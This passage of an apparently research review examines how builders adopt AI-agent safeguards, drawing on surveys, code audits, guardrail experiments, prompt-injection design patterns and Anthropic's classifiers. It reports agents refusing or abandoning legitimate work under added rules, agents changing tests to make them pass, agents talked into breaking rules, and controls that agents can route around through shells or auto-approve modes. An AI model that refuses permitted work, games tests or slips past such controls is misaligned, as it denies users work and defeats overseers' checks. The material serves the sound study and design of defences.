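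Builders also seem to know what kind of safeguard to use against the worst actions. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the prompt, by intercepting tool calls, minimising the agent's permissions, using a sandbox or requiring a person's authorisation, rather than just telling the model to be careful. This was one of the three highest-rated of the study's 12 practices. Respondents were rating effectiveness, so the figure doesn't measure how many of them had adopted the practice.

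Lack of knowledge therefore seems to explain weak evaluation better than it explains missing sandboxes. Builders can recognise the value of a sandbox without knowing how to measure whether their agent gives safe advice. This way of reconciling the two surveys is tentative, because they reached different people and Gao and colleagues asked about AI safety in general.

### Developers' concerns and recorded incidents

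Gao and colleagues also compared developers' concerns with 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI systems. Two researchers sorted the incidents by the kinds of concern raised in the interviews, and an incident could fall under more than one. Survey respondents had rated the importance of each concern from 1 to 5.

| Concern | Average importance | Incidents |
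|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content in fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 66 |
| Data leaks from the model | 4.55 | 18 |
| Unsafe content in pre-training data | 4.52 | 4 |
| Unsafe storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 27 |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 242 |
| Unreliable models | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 283 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 270 |

The three concerns with the lowest scores accounted for the most incidents, and unreliable models alone accounted for half. If developers choose safeguards according to these scores, they may put too much effort into their data and too little into how the finished product behaves and how people use it.

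The mismatch supports only limited conclusions. All the scores were high, and the highest was only 0.35 points above the lowest. The database depends on public reports, and outsiders are more likely to notice a chatbot's offensive answer than a flaw in its training data. It also includes products such as self-driving cars, which are unlike most of the software the respondents built. In the interviews, developers raised harmful output more often than any other concern, so they were aware of it.

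Developers reported ensuring the quality of their data more often than any other practice, and collecting users' feedback on safety least often. About 13% said they never collected it. A team that doesn't ask its users about safety can easily miss unreliable answers and unintended uses, since these often appear only after release.

### Comparing the two groups

The table sets the answers from users of formal methods beside those from people who build agents and other AI software.

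| Factor | Users of formal methods | Builders of agents and other AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 of 29 proof users weighed it against the benefits; Dezyne users reported faster delivery | 74% lacked money or time; the price of running a model rarely worried agent teams |
| Expertise | 19 of 29 proof users called it a barrier | 86% saw gaps in knowledge; 83% lacked staff |
| Incremental value | 22 of 29 proof users tied it to critical software; 5 of 7 Dezyne users said quality can be assessed without formal methods | Agent teams liked limits that improved reliability; 64% of developers said safety can reduce performance |
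| Unclear goals | 11 of 29 proof users wanted well-defined requirements | 79% found policy unclear; 18 of 20 builders of coding agents lacked a trustworthy way to judge output |

The figures for AI developers (74%) and proof users (ten out of 29) can't show which group cares more about cost, because the developers only had to agree with a problem listed in a questionnaire, whereas the proof users had to bring it up themselves. The other 19 proof users may also think that proof is expensive. It is more useful to compare what each group means by the complaint.

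Both groups seem to worry most about the cost of people's time. Proof takes skilled labour, and so does building a realistic test for an agent. Agent teams were happy to pay for expensive models because they saved experts' time. Agent teams should therefore be more willing to adopt a safeguard that uses more computing but little labour than one that is cheap to run but takes weeks to set up.

Engineers who lack expertise in proof can learn it from experienced people, although it is a difficult skill. AI developers often have nobody to learn from because the field hasn't settled on a method. One developer told Gao and colleagues that there were no agreed best practices for monitoring a model after release. Training courses could help a company adopt proof, but they can't teach a standard way of monitoring agents until somebody develops one.

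Engineers who use formal proofs judge whether a proof adds enough value mainly by whether the system is critical, and many AI products would fail that test. Only about 9% of respondents to Gao and colleagues' survey described a safety-critical system, one whose failure could cause death, major property damage or environmental harm. If agent builders also save their most demanding methods for critical systems, most will not use formal verification. They may still adopt a sandbox or a step limit, because preventing everyday errors can be enough to justify the effort.

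Unclear goals are probably the closest parallel. A useful evaluation needs some idea of a good answer, much as a proof needs a specification. But builders don't have to define everything an agent should do to limit it. An insurance company may struggle to define a good assessment of a claim but easily state that the agent can read claims and not change them. Narrow rules like this avoid much of the specification problem that limits the use of proof, but the company can't use them to check whether the agent assessed a claim correctly.

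### How well the answers predict adoption

The samples leave out many of the people who matter most for predicting adoption, and they include almost no engineers who looked at a method and rejected it. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 17 help develop tools that they use. Managers at the company behind Dezyne chose the pool of users for Chiari and colleagues' interviews and may have left out less enthusiastic ones. Among the 216 people in Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, only ten had never used formal methods in any domain and didn't intend to. Pan and colleagues deliberately studied agents that had reached real users, and 15 of the 20 builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed worked at large technology companies.

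The people who complain most about a method may also be the ones most likely to use it. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that experienced users rated the obstacles as tough more often than beginners did, perhaps because beginners had not met the difficulties yet. Yet the more experience people had with a type of formal method, the more likely they were to want to use it again. Proof users' complaints therefore help explain what makes proof difficult, but they are poor evidence of why other engineers never try it. Answers from respondents who planned to use formal methods less are more relevant to that question, and their top obstacle was poor tools.

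Engineers' stated plans are also an unreliable guide to adoption. Respondents in that survey intended to use formal methods more in every named industry. Several years later, Brugger and colleagues still described industry's adoption of verification as limited. Nobody followed up with the respondents, so they may have carried out their own plans, but those plans were a poor forecast for industry as a whole.

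People may also exaggerate what they already do, or use the same words for very different amounts of work. More than four in five of Gao and colleagues' respondents said that testing how safely a model behaves was a regular or priority task, but 25 of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues had no published results from internal safety tests. The two studies covered different products, and companies can test without publishing. In the interviews, developers who could all truthfully say they tested regularly described very different methods. One picked some questions at random and checked whether the model answered safely, while others combined automatic measures with expert review.

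Some of the stated barriers may be excuses, since it's more comfortable to blame missing benchmarks than to admit that safety would have delayed a release. The trade-off between safety and performance got the least agreement of any challenge in Gao and colleagues' survey, which could mean it's the least common problem or the most embarrassing to admit. The builder who spoke of working with eyes closed admitted to this trade-off in a confidential interview. Anonymous questionnaires should encourage honesty too, but they give people less room to explain what they gave up and why.

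People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. Facebook's engineers ignored Infer's warnings when they came in a nightly list, but acted on most of its warnings once it ran in code review. If an interviewer had asked why they ignored the list, many might have blamed false alarms. Agent builders could be equally mistaken about what stops them. A team that says it has no sandbox because it lacks expertise might keep one running for years if it were on by default.

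## What agent builders ship: audits of code and products

Auditors read an agent's code, settings and documents and count the safeguards they find, whereas interviewers rely on builders' answers. Auditors learn little about why a builder left a safeguard out, but they can include agents whose builders would never have agreed to an interview.

### Safeguards in 157 open-source projects

Dai and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, with phrases such as "coding agent" and "browser agent". The searches returned 5,852 results, including duplicates. The researchers kept the 157 projects that had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) in May 2026, connected to a language model, included something that could run, and let the model act through at least one channel, such as a shell or a browser. Of these, 72 were software engineering agents or coding assistants, and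 31 were personal assistants. The other 54 did research, operated browsers or were built for a particular field.

Reviewers read each project's documentation, source code, settings and tests, then labelled what the agent could do and what limited it. They had to support every label with something in the repository. They developed the labels as they went along, using automated search and language models to help find candidates and checking those by hand. They didn't measure how often two people would choose the same label, so differences of a few percentage points between safeguards mean little.

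In 148 of the projects, the agent could run commands. Of these, 137 (93%) had approval controls, 103 (70%) had sandboxing and 98 (66%) had permission policies. Dai and colleagues don't report how many had all three, but given these totals, the number must be between 42 and 98.

The share of projects that ask a person before running a command must be lower than 93%, by an unknown amount, because that figure also includes other kinds of approval controls. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, counts because it asks the user to confirm actions. Cherry Studio, a desktop AI application, counts because it requires an access token on sensitive parts of its local API. A token keeps strangers out, but it does little to stop a bad command that the agent chooses while working for its owner.

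The shares also barely change with the kind of action. Approval controls appear in 92% to 94% of projects whether the agent runs commands, handles credentials, loads plugins or controls a browser. Sandboxing stays between 69% and 70% for commands, files and credentials. These figures would probably vary more if the reviewers had matched every control to the action it protects, so they are best read as the share of projects that have the control somewhere.

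### Controls that cover one route and miss another

An agent can usually do the same thing in several ways. Suppose it can delete a file with a built-in file tool, a shell command or a plugin, and only the file tool requires approval. An auditor who looks for approval controls will find one, but the agent can still delete the file without approval.

Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes of this kind in 152 of the 157 projects. In 123 projects, they also found a possible path from a checked action to a less restricted mode, such as an automatic mode or a setup script. They describe these as situations that need review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. In one project, hexstrike-ai, an API route with no login could reach the host computer's shell, and the reviewers found no sandbox.

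They recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects. A rule about a secret key would then apply however the agent tries to read the key. For each dangerous route, they also suggest a test that fails if someone removes the control. This takes more work than adding a confirmation box to one tool, because the builder first has to list every route. A sandbox can save some of that work if all the routes run inside it.

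### What the projects test

Of the 157 projects, 137 (87.3%) had ordinary software tests, which check, for example, that a program reads a tool's arguments correctly. Security or safety tests appeared in 95 projects (60.5%), and 78 (49.7%) had evaluations, benchmarks or exercises resembling an attack. Only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or other adversarial input.

Even among projects where Dai and colleagues considered untrusted text a relevant risk, 97.8% had no matching adversarial test. One was Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its developers test that the agent can't visit forbidden sites, that misleading login text in a web address doesn't defeat the block, and that password fields stay hidden from the model. But under the study's rules, they had no test of whether a malicious page could trick the agent into misusing sites it is allowed to visit.

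Testing a site filter takes one run per address, because the filter gives the same answer every time. Testing for prompt injection requires someone to devise an attack and run the model against it, and the model's behaviour can vary. If an attack succeeds in 2% of runs, a builder who tries it 20 times has a one in three chance of seeing it succeed, and would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. Builders of coding agents complained in interviews about this kind of variation, so it may partly explain why prompt injection tests are rare.

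These counts record only whether a protection is present, so a project whose sandbox contains every command gets the same label as one whose sandbox lets some commands escape. The audit also leaves out protections outside the repository, such as those of the company that hosts the model. Because it covers popular open-source projects, including many coding and browser agents, it provides little evidence about small prototypes or companies' internal agents.

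### Which safeguards are on by default

A second audit, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), records whether safeguards run by default. It covers 40 coding agents, 27 of them treated as open source, and checks each for ten mechanisms. Two researchers and three language models separately rated all 400 combinations of agent and mechanism, and a rating stood if at least three of the five agreed. Human reviewers settled the 18 cases without that agreement.

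The auditors confirmed that 205 of the 400 mechanisms were present and 83 were absent. For the other 112, the evidence was missing or contradictory. Users had to switch on 109 of the 205. However, the 205 include auto-approve mode, one of the ten types of mechanism, which skips confirmations and is therefore safer when off. Excluding it, the auditors confirmed 175 safeguards, of which 92 (53%) were on by default.

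The table shows four mechanisms for which Zhu and colleagues describe the defaults.

| Mechanism | Agents confirmed to have it | On by default | User must turn it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 31 | 1 | 30 |
| Auto-approve mode | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Permissions for external tools | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| Activity logs | 22 | 20 | 2 |

Builders mostly leave read-only mode off, presumably because a coding agent that can't change files is of little use for most jobs. Logs, which rarely get in anyone's way, are usually on. This fits the earlier evidence from static analysis that engineers tolerate tools that seldom interrupt them. The auto-approve row fits less well, because confirmations do interrupt people, yet in 26 of the 30 agents with an auto-approve mode, users have to choose to skip them. Builders seem willing to make an interruption the default when users can easily turn it off. The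 audit doesn't cover how many users turn confirmations off.

Prompt injection filters were the rarest mechanism that the auditors report in detail. The auditors confirmed that four of the 40 agents had such filters and that 13 did not.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents and also shows how widely safety effort varies. The simplest agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines long, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system on three platforms. The two would score the same on a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent has safety controls.

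Mini-SWE-Agent's limits take almost no effort to build and save its users money. Codex's sandbox needs separate work for each operating system, which is easier for a large company to do. Barbaste and colleagues don't measure how much work either takes, but the contrast suggests that small projects can adopt a limit long before they can build their own sandbox.

Builders also copy one another. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 versions of eight systems and found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, the points at which an agent can run a user's own script. This should make it easier for a company that has written a script to block dangerous commands in one agent to reuse it in the other. Over the same three months, builders moved rules about behaviour out of the prompt and into configuration, where ordinary software can enforce them.

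### What companies disclose about 30 products

Outsiders can't read the code of most commercial agents. The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues covers 30 products as of 31 December 2025, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. Of these, 12 were chat applications with tools, 5 operated browsers, and 13 were platforms businesses use to automate work. The researchers chose products that were widely used or came from large or prominent developers, so these companies could generally afford more safety work than a volunteer project.

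Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Nine, mostly developer tools and browser agents, had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Bug bounties or programmes for reporting security flaws covered 18 agents.

Makers of consumer agents typically built safeguards in. Eight agents had limits on what their tools could do, and seven had defences against prompt injection. Makers of agent-building platforms, by contrast, generally left safeguards to their customers. Seven of the 13 business platforms described ways to add guardrails but documented no sandbox.

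ChatGPT Agent is an example of the first approach. It works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, its terminal has limited network access, and it asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying. On HubSpot's business platform, customers shape an agent's limits through tool permissions and user roles. The split may exist partly because OpenAI can decide that any purchase needs approval, but HubSpot can't know which of a customer's records an agent should leave alone. The customer has to write that rule, and may not do so.

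Not all consumer products were cautious, though. Perplexity's browser agent Comet ran without approval steps after a user started a task, and the researchers found no documented sandbox. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety evaluation of Comet.

Developers said more about the model than about the agent built on it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents showed frontier levels of autonomy, but the developers of only four of these disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer argues that developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. Testing only the model can miss faults in the agent's tools, memory or permissions.

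Companies documented compliance with general business standards, such as those for information security, more often than they documented AI safety frameworks. Five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, while ten had no documented AI safety framework. Business customers often ask for security certificates before they buy, so having one helps a company sell. The high-assurance manufacturer in Dodds's account cared about its compliance tests for much the same reason.

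### Undisclosed or unused

In the Index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" when they confirmed that something was absent and "None found" when they found no public information about it. Even for open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code, so they could miss a working sandbox that the documentation didn't mention.

A company can test an agent and still tell outsiders almost nothing about the test. HubSpot, for example, reports that a firm called PacketLabs carried out penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, but gives no method or results. Companies may also keep the details of a filter private so that attackers can't study it.

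The audit by Zhu and colleagues shows roughly how much an auditor's findings depend on access to code. They couldn't determine the status of 53% of the mechanisms in closed-source agents, compared with 16% in those they treated as open source. They couldn't determine it for prompt injection filters in any of the 13 closed products. Across all 40 agents, the share with such a filter could be as low as 10%, if none of the unknown cases has one, or as high as 68%, if all do.

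Sandboxing looks much rarer in the Index (30% of products) than in the open-source audit (70% of projects that can run commands). Much of that gap could arise because the Index is based on documents and the audit on code. The products differ too, since an agent that only updates customer records has less need of a sandbox than one that runs commands. Dai and colleagues also gave credit for any relevant mechanism in the repository. These figures therefore don't show whether companies or volunteers use sandboxes more.

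Non-disclosure still makes safeguards harder to observe, which Rogers's theory predicts will slow their spread. If neither of two companies describes how its agent is isolated, customers can't choose the agent with better isolation and other builders can't copy it. Comparing public documents is therefore useful, but only as a measure of what buyers and competitors can see.

### Limits in tool servers

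Many agents get their tools from separate programs called tool servers, which often use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, looked for safeguards in public repositories of these servers and the software that connects to them. The only safeguards they counted were limits on input size, request rate, repeated loops and spending.

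They first scanned 3,830 repositories, usually reading only one file from each, and confirmed a safeguard in 71 (1.9%). They then picked 100 repositories at random to read in full. Of the 95 that were still public, 17 (17.9%) had a confirmed safeguard. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 12% and 27%. The first scan had missed 16 of these 17, which is a good reason to distrust any audit that reads only a project's main file.

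| Type of limit | Repositories out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Repeated loops or steps | 9 |
| Rate of requests | 7 |
| Size of input | 5 |
| Spending | 1 |

Some repositories had more than one type, but none had all four. The figures leave out limits that exist only in a running server's settings, and search terms can miss unusual code. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 70% for sandboxing, because Zhang and colleagues looked for a much narrower set of controls in a different kind of software.

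Who pays may partly explain why there was only one spending limit. A limit on requests benefits a server's maintainer by preventing overload. A spending limit mostly protects someone else, because whoever runs the agent normally pays for the model. Agent teams, which pay that bill themselves, gave saving money as a reason for limiting their agents' steps. Still, a comparison of one repository with seven is weak evidence for this explanation, and an agent's builder may sensibly set the spending limit in the agent instead.

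### Features of common and rare safeguards

The next table ranks the safeguards that Dai and colleagues counted. Uptake is the share of projects that use a safeguard, out of those with the relevant ability, such as running commands. For the four kinds of test, it is the share of all 157 projects. The ratings in the other columns are rough judgements. "Cost" means the builder's own time and money, and "specification" means how much someone has to spell out before the safeguard is useful.

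| Safeguard | Uptake | Cost | Expertise | Specification | Visible to users | Fit with existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval controls | 93% of 148 | Low | Low | Low | High | High |
| Ordinary tests | 87% of 157 | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Limits on sites and browser data | 73% of 119 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Registration of plugins | 73% of 144 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |
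| Sandboxing | 70% of 148 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Permission policies | 66% of 148 | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Protection of passwords and keys | 64% of 155 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Security or safety tests | 61% of 157 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluations and attack exercises | 50% of 157 | High | High | High | Low | Medium |
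| Prompt injection and other adversarial tests | 5% of 157 | High | High | Medium | Low | Low |

Required expertise is the best predictor of uptake. The four most common safeguards are the four that an ordinary programmer can add without special training, and the two rarest need the most skill. Cost separates the two rarest from the other eight but explains little of the ranking among those eight. Fit with existing tools also matters for the most and least common safeguards. Builders already had test runners and login systems before they had agents, but most would have to find or invent a good set of prompt injection attacks.

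Visibility to users is a weaker predictor of adoption. Users see approval prompts all the time, and those are common, but so are ordinary tests, which hardly any user sees. Builders also adopt some safeguards that need a specification. Two-thirds of the projects that can run commands have permission policies, even though somebody has to write the rules. Such a policy can be as short as a list of forbidden commands.

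Policies that vary by user are harder to build than a single list of forbidden commands for everybody, because the builder needs a way to learn what each person wants without asking constantly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for such policies and compared them with five commercial agents. It found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic designs and the commercial products.

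Approval controls may be popular partly because they take builders little work. Users do the checking afterwards, one request at a time, and the table's rating leaves out their time. If the rating included it, approval would no longer look like a low-effort safeguard. Plugin registration also gives builders something to review with almost no extra work, because an agent often needs a list of its plugins to use them at all.

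These patterns are too weak for a statistical test. There are only ten safeguards, the same projects appear in most of the rows, and whoever rates a safeguard already knows how common it is. The features also overlap, since the methods that need experts tend to be the expensive ones. Changing one rating can undo the neatest result, that the four most common safeguards are the ones that need little expertise. It would no longer hold if limiting a browser to certain sites were rated as needing medium expertise. The large difference between ordinary tests and adversarial tests would remain under any reasonable change in the ratings, but the three-point difference between plugin registration and sandboxing might not hold up if a second reviewer checked it.

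Another possible explanation is that adversarial tests are newer. Programmers have written ordinary tests for decades, while prompt injection is a recent problem, so adversarial tests may still be at an early stage of adoption. A single audit measures adoption at only one point in time, so it can't show whether a method is spreading slowly or is just new.

The table also doesn't show how much each safeguard adds to the others, because a repository doesn't reveal this. Adversarial tests could be very valuable to a project that has never attacked its own agent. Their rarity suggests that builders don't adopt a method just because it could be valuable, at least while they find it hard to use or don't recognise the benefit.

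None of the audits counts formally checked rules separately. Such rules would rate high on cost, expertise and specification and low on visibility, so the pattern predicts they are rare. The 66% figure for permission policies suggests an easier starting point. A builder who already keeps a list of allowed actions has written part of a specification, and a tool that checked the list for gaps would require much less of the builder than a proof project started from scratch.

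Repeating the audit could help distinguish between the explanations for missing adversarial tests. Suppose someone releases a free set of prompt injection attacks that runs inside the test software builders already use. If builders skip these tests mainly because they are difficult, uptake should rise quickly from 5%, and fastest in projects that already have security tests. If builders don't think the tests are worth having, most will ignore the new set even though trying it takes almost no effort.

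## Experiments on the cost and benefit of agent safeguards

Experimenters can run the same agent with and without a safeguard and compare its errors, completed tasks and running costs. An audit can count the agents that have a safeguard, but it can't show how those agents would behave without it. The experiments therefore give the most direct figures on two of the candidate predictors, cost and added value, though most of them use artificial tasks.

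### Rules enforced in ordinary code

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) first reviewed the requirements in 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent security and safety. In 49, the designers gave the agent no safety requirements and expected it to follow common sense. In another 19, they gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. So 85% of the benchmarks had no requirement that anyone could check. Only seven clearly had one, and the remaining five gave too little information to tell.

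Unstated requirements can contradict each other without anyone noticing. In one task in CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for business agents, the agent is supposed to refuse a question about whether a sales lead is qualified, because answering would violate privacy. In another task, it is supposed to answer an almost identical question, so no single rule fits both.

Five benchmarks had checkable rules that applied to every task, and each of them tested agents built for a single field, such as airline bookings. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. Listing what an agent must not do is much easier when the agent has one job and a few tools.

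The researchers then asked how many checkable requirements a symbolic guardrail could enforce. For an airline agent, such a guardrail can be a few lines inside the tool that cancels tickets:

```
cancel_ticket(user, ticket):
    if ticket.user != user:         refuse, "not this user's ticket"
    if part of the trip is flown:   refuse, "flight already flown"
    cancel the ticket
```

The check returns the same result whatever the model's reason for calling the tool. Hong and colleagues reviewed the requirements of three benchmarks and excluded sentences that only gave information or that the agent's behaviour couldn't fulfil.

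| Benchmark | Agent | Requirements | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 |

In total, code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or making the user confirm an action. The other five, all medical, needed software that tracks the order of actions or the movement of information. The 74% depends on the mix of benchmarks. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. In the two benchmarks that came with their own policies, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%.

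Most of the rest concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or matters of judgement. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, which requires judging what counts as asking. A builder could write code that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but this would frustrate customers who phrase the request differently.

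Finally, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the guardrails. The agents had the full rules in their prompts either way.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20%, and 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
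| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations fell to zero with guardrails, but this was certain in advance because the guardrails block exactly the actions that the researchers counted as violations. The more informative findings are that agents often broke rules they had just been given, and that the guardrails didn't reduce task success. The gains in success were statistically significant only for the car and medical tests. In the medical test, an agent with the benchmark's original, more general tools succeeded 64% of the time, and the increase from 64% to 67% could be due to chance.

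The researchers attribute this to the error message a blocked agent gets, which gives the reason for the block, so the agent can try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. If that holds in real products, the developers who told Gao and colleagues that safety measures reduce performance may be thinking of other safeguards.

Guardrails add less when the model makes fewer mistakes. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, both now well behind the best models, cut violations in airline tasks from 52% to 20% without a guardrail. But in 50 further medical tasks, where a simulated user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of runs. Guardrails should therefore remain more useful for agents that deal with hostile strangers than for agents that serve only their owners.

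### Rules given as instructions

Builders can add written rules to an agent without changing any of its tools. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) derived 15 such rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. Under one rule, an agent fixing a bug exposed by a failing test must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test. Before acting on an instruction, the agent loads only the rules that apply to that kind of work, but nothing forces it to follow them.

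Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 new tasks, using Claude Code with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The agent did every task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Result | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 207 of 300 (69.0%) | 80 of 300 (26.7%) |
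| Runs that handled the whole task correctly | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |
| Runs that finished all the legitimate work | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) |
| Runs that refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0 | 58 (19.3%) |
| Average cost per run | $0.158 | $0.162 |
| Average time per run | 93.3 seconds | 97.0 seconds |

Abnormal runs fell by 61.4% in relative terms, while cost rose by 2.5% and time by 3.9%. The extra cost over 300 runs was about $1.20, or roughly one cent for each abnormal run avoided.

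The needless refusals are a much larger drawback. With the rules, there were 127 fewer abnormal runs and 58 more refusals, so the rules are worth adopting unless a refusal is more than about 2.2 times as bad for the builder as an abnormal run. A builder whose agent can delete a customer's database would probably accept that tradeoff, but a builder whose agent can at worst produce an untidy file that somebody will review anyway might not.

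Every test task contained a trap, but most ordinary tasks don't, so the rules would prevent fewer abnormal runs in daily work. The experiment can't show whether refusals would also become rarer. All the tasks used the same code repository, and the reviewers could see which runs had the rules.

Instructions can cover things that are hard to check in code, such as whether a change to a test is legitimate. However, 80 of the 300 runs were still abnormal, and the agents that Hong and colleagues tested also broke rules in their prompts. A builder who wants to prevent an action entirely has to block it in code.

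### Security from narrower agents

Another approach is to limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on the principle that such text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Each design limits the agent's freedom to act.

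| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Reacting to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing its plan halfway |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models read one document each and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free discussion of what the documents contain |
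| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Planning around the details of the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Using the request's wording in the reply |

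For example, a user might ask an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant first commits to reading the calendar and emailing one address. Text in a calendar entry then can't add another action or change the recipient, but the pattern doesn't guarantee that the message will be accurate.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze ten applications, including a customer service chatbot and a software engineering agent. They reason from the structure of each design and don't measure success rates, so they describe the drawbacks as tasks the agent can no longer do. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model.

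Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already used largely fixed workflows, so they would lose little by adopting a pattern that fixes the agent's plan in advance. The same pattern can remove most of the value of a general coding agent, which customers buy for its freedom to choose its own steps. These patterns should therefore spread first among narrow business agents.

### Constitutional Classifiers

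Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the few safeguards with public figures on how their cost has changed over time. They are smaller models that monitor conversations and block dangerous information, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content.

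In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explicitly aimed for reasonable cost, prompt replies and few false alarms, as well as protection. Their prototype held up well against attack, but according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it refused too many harmless questions and took so much computing that it might not have been practical to deploy. An updated version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

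The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses far less compute. It screens all traffic with a probe, a very small calculation on the internal signals the model already produces. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Facebook's Zoncolan treats its less certain warnings in a similar way.

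| | Updated version, February 2025 | Successor, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than with no classifier | 0.05% of real queries |
| How Anthropic measured refusals | A sample of 5,000 conversations | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

For a company that spends $1 million a year on running models, the extra computing would fall from $237,000 to about $10,000. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38-point rise was only about 19 conversations in the sample and wasn't statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues compared systems on real traffic, a classifier of the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries and the new one refused 0.050%, about a third less. The month of traffic came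 from a shadow deployment, in which the system ran alongside the real product to record what it would have blocked.

Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about eight months before the paper on a successor that needs less computing appeared. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed commitments, requires stronger protection for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had this capability but couldn't rule it out. The report calls the extra computing "moderate" and says Anthropic offers exemptions to vetted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block.

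Research on cost therefore mattered early, when it turned an impractical prototype into something a company could run. A policy commitment then brought the classifiers into a product while they were still fairly expensive. The later cost reduction may matter more for keeping them in use and extending them to more models. Only someone with access to a model's internal signals can build such a probe, so a company that rents a model can't copy the method. The model's provider may still protect that company's agents without the company having to decide to adopt the safeguard.

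The classifiers are now cheaper to run, but it is still unclear how many harmless requests they block. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously and sent blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because it is a share of whole sessions and covers more topics.

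Anthropic at first chose to block almost all biology requests to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. By August, the company had rewritten the rules, retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It again chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

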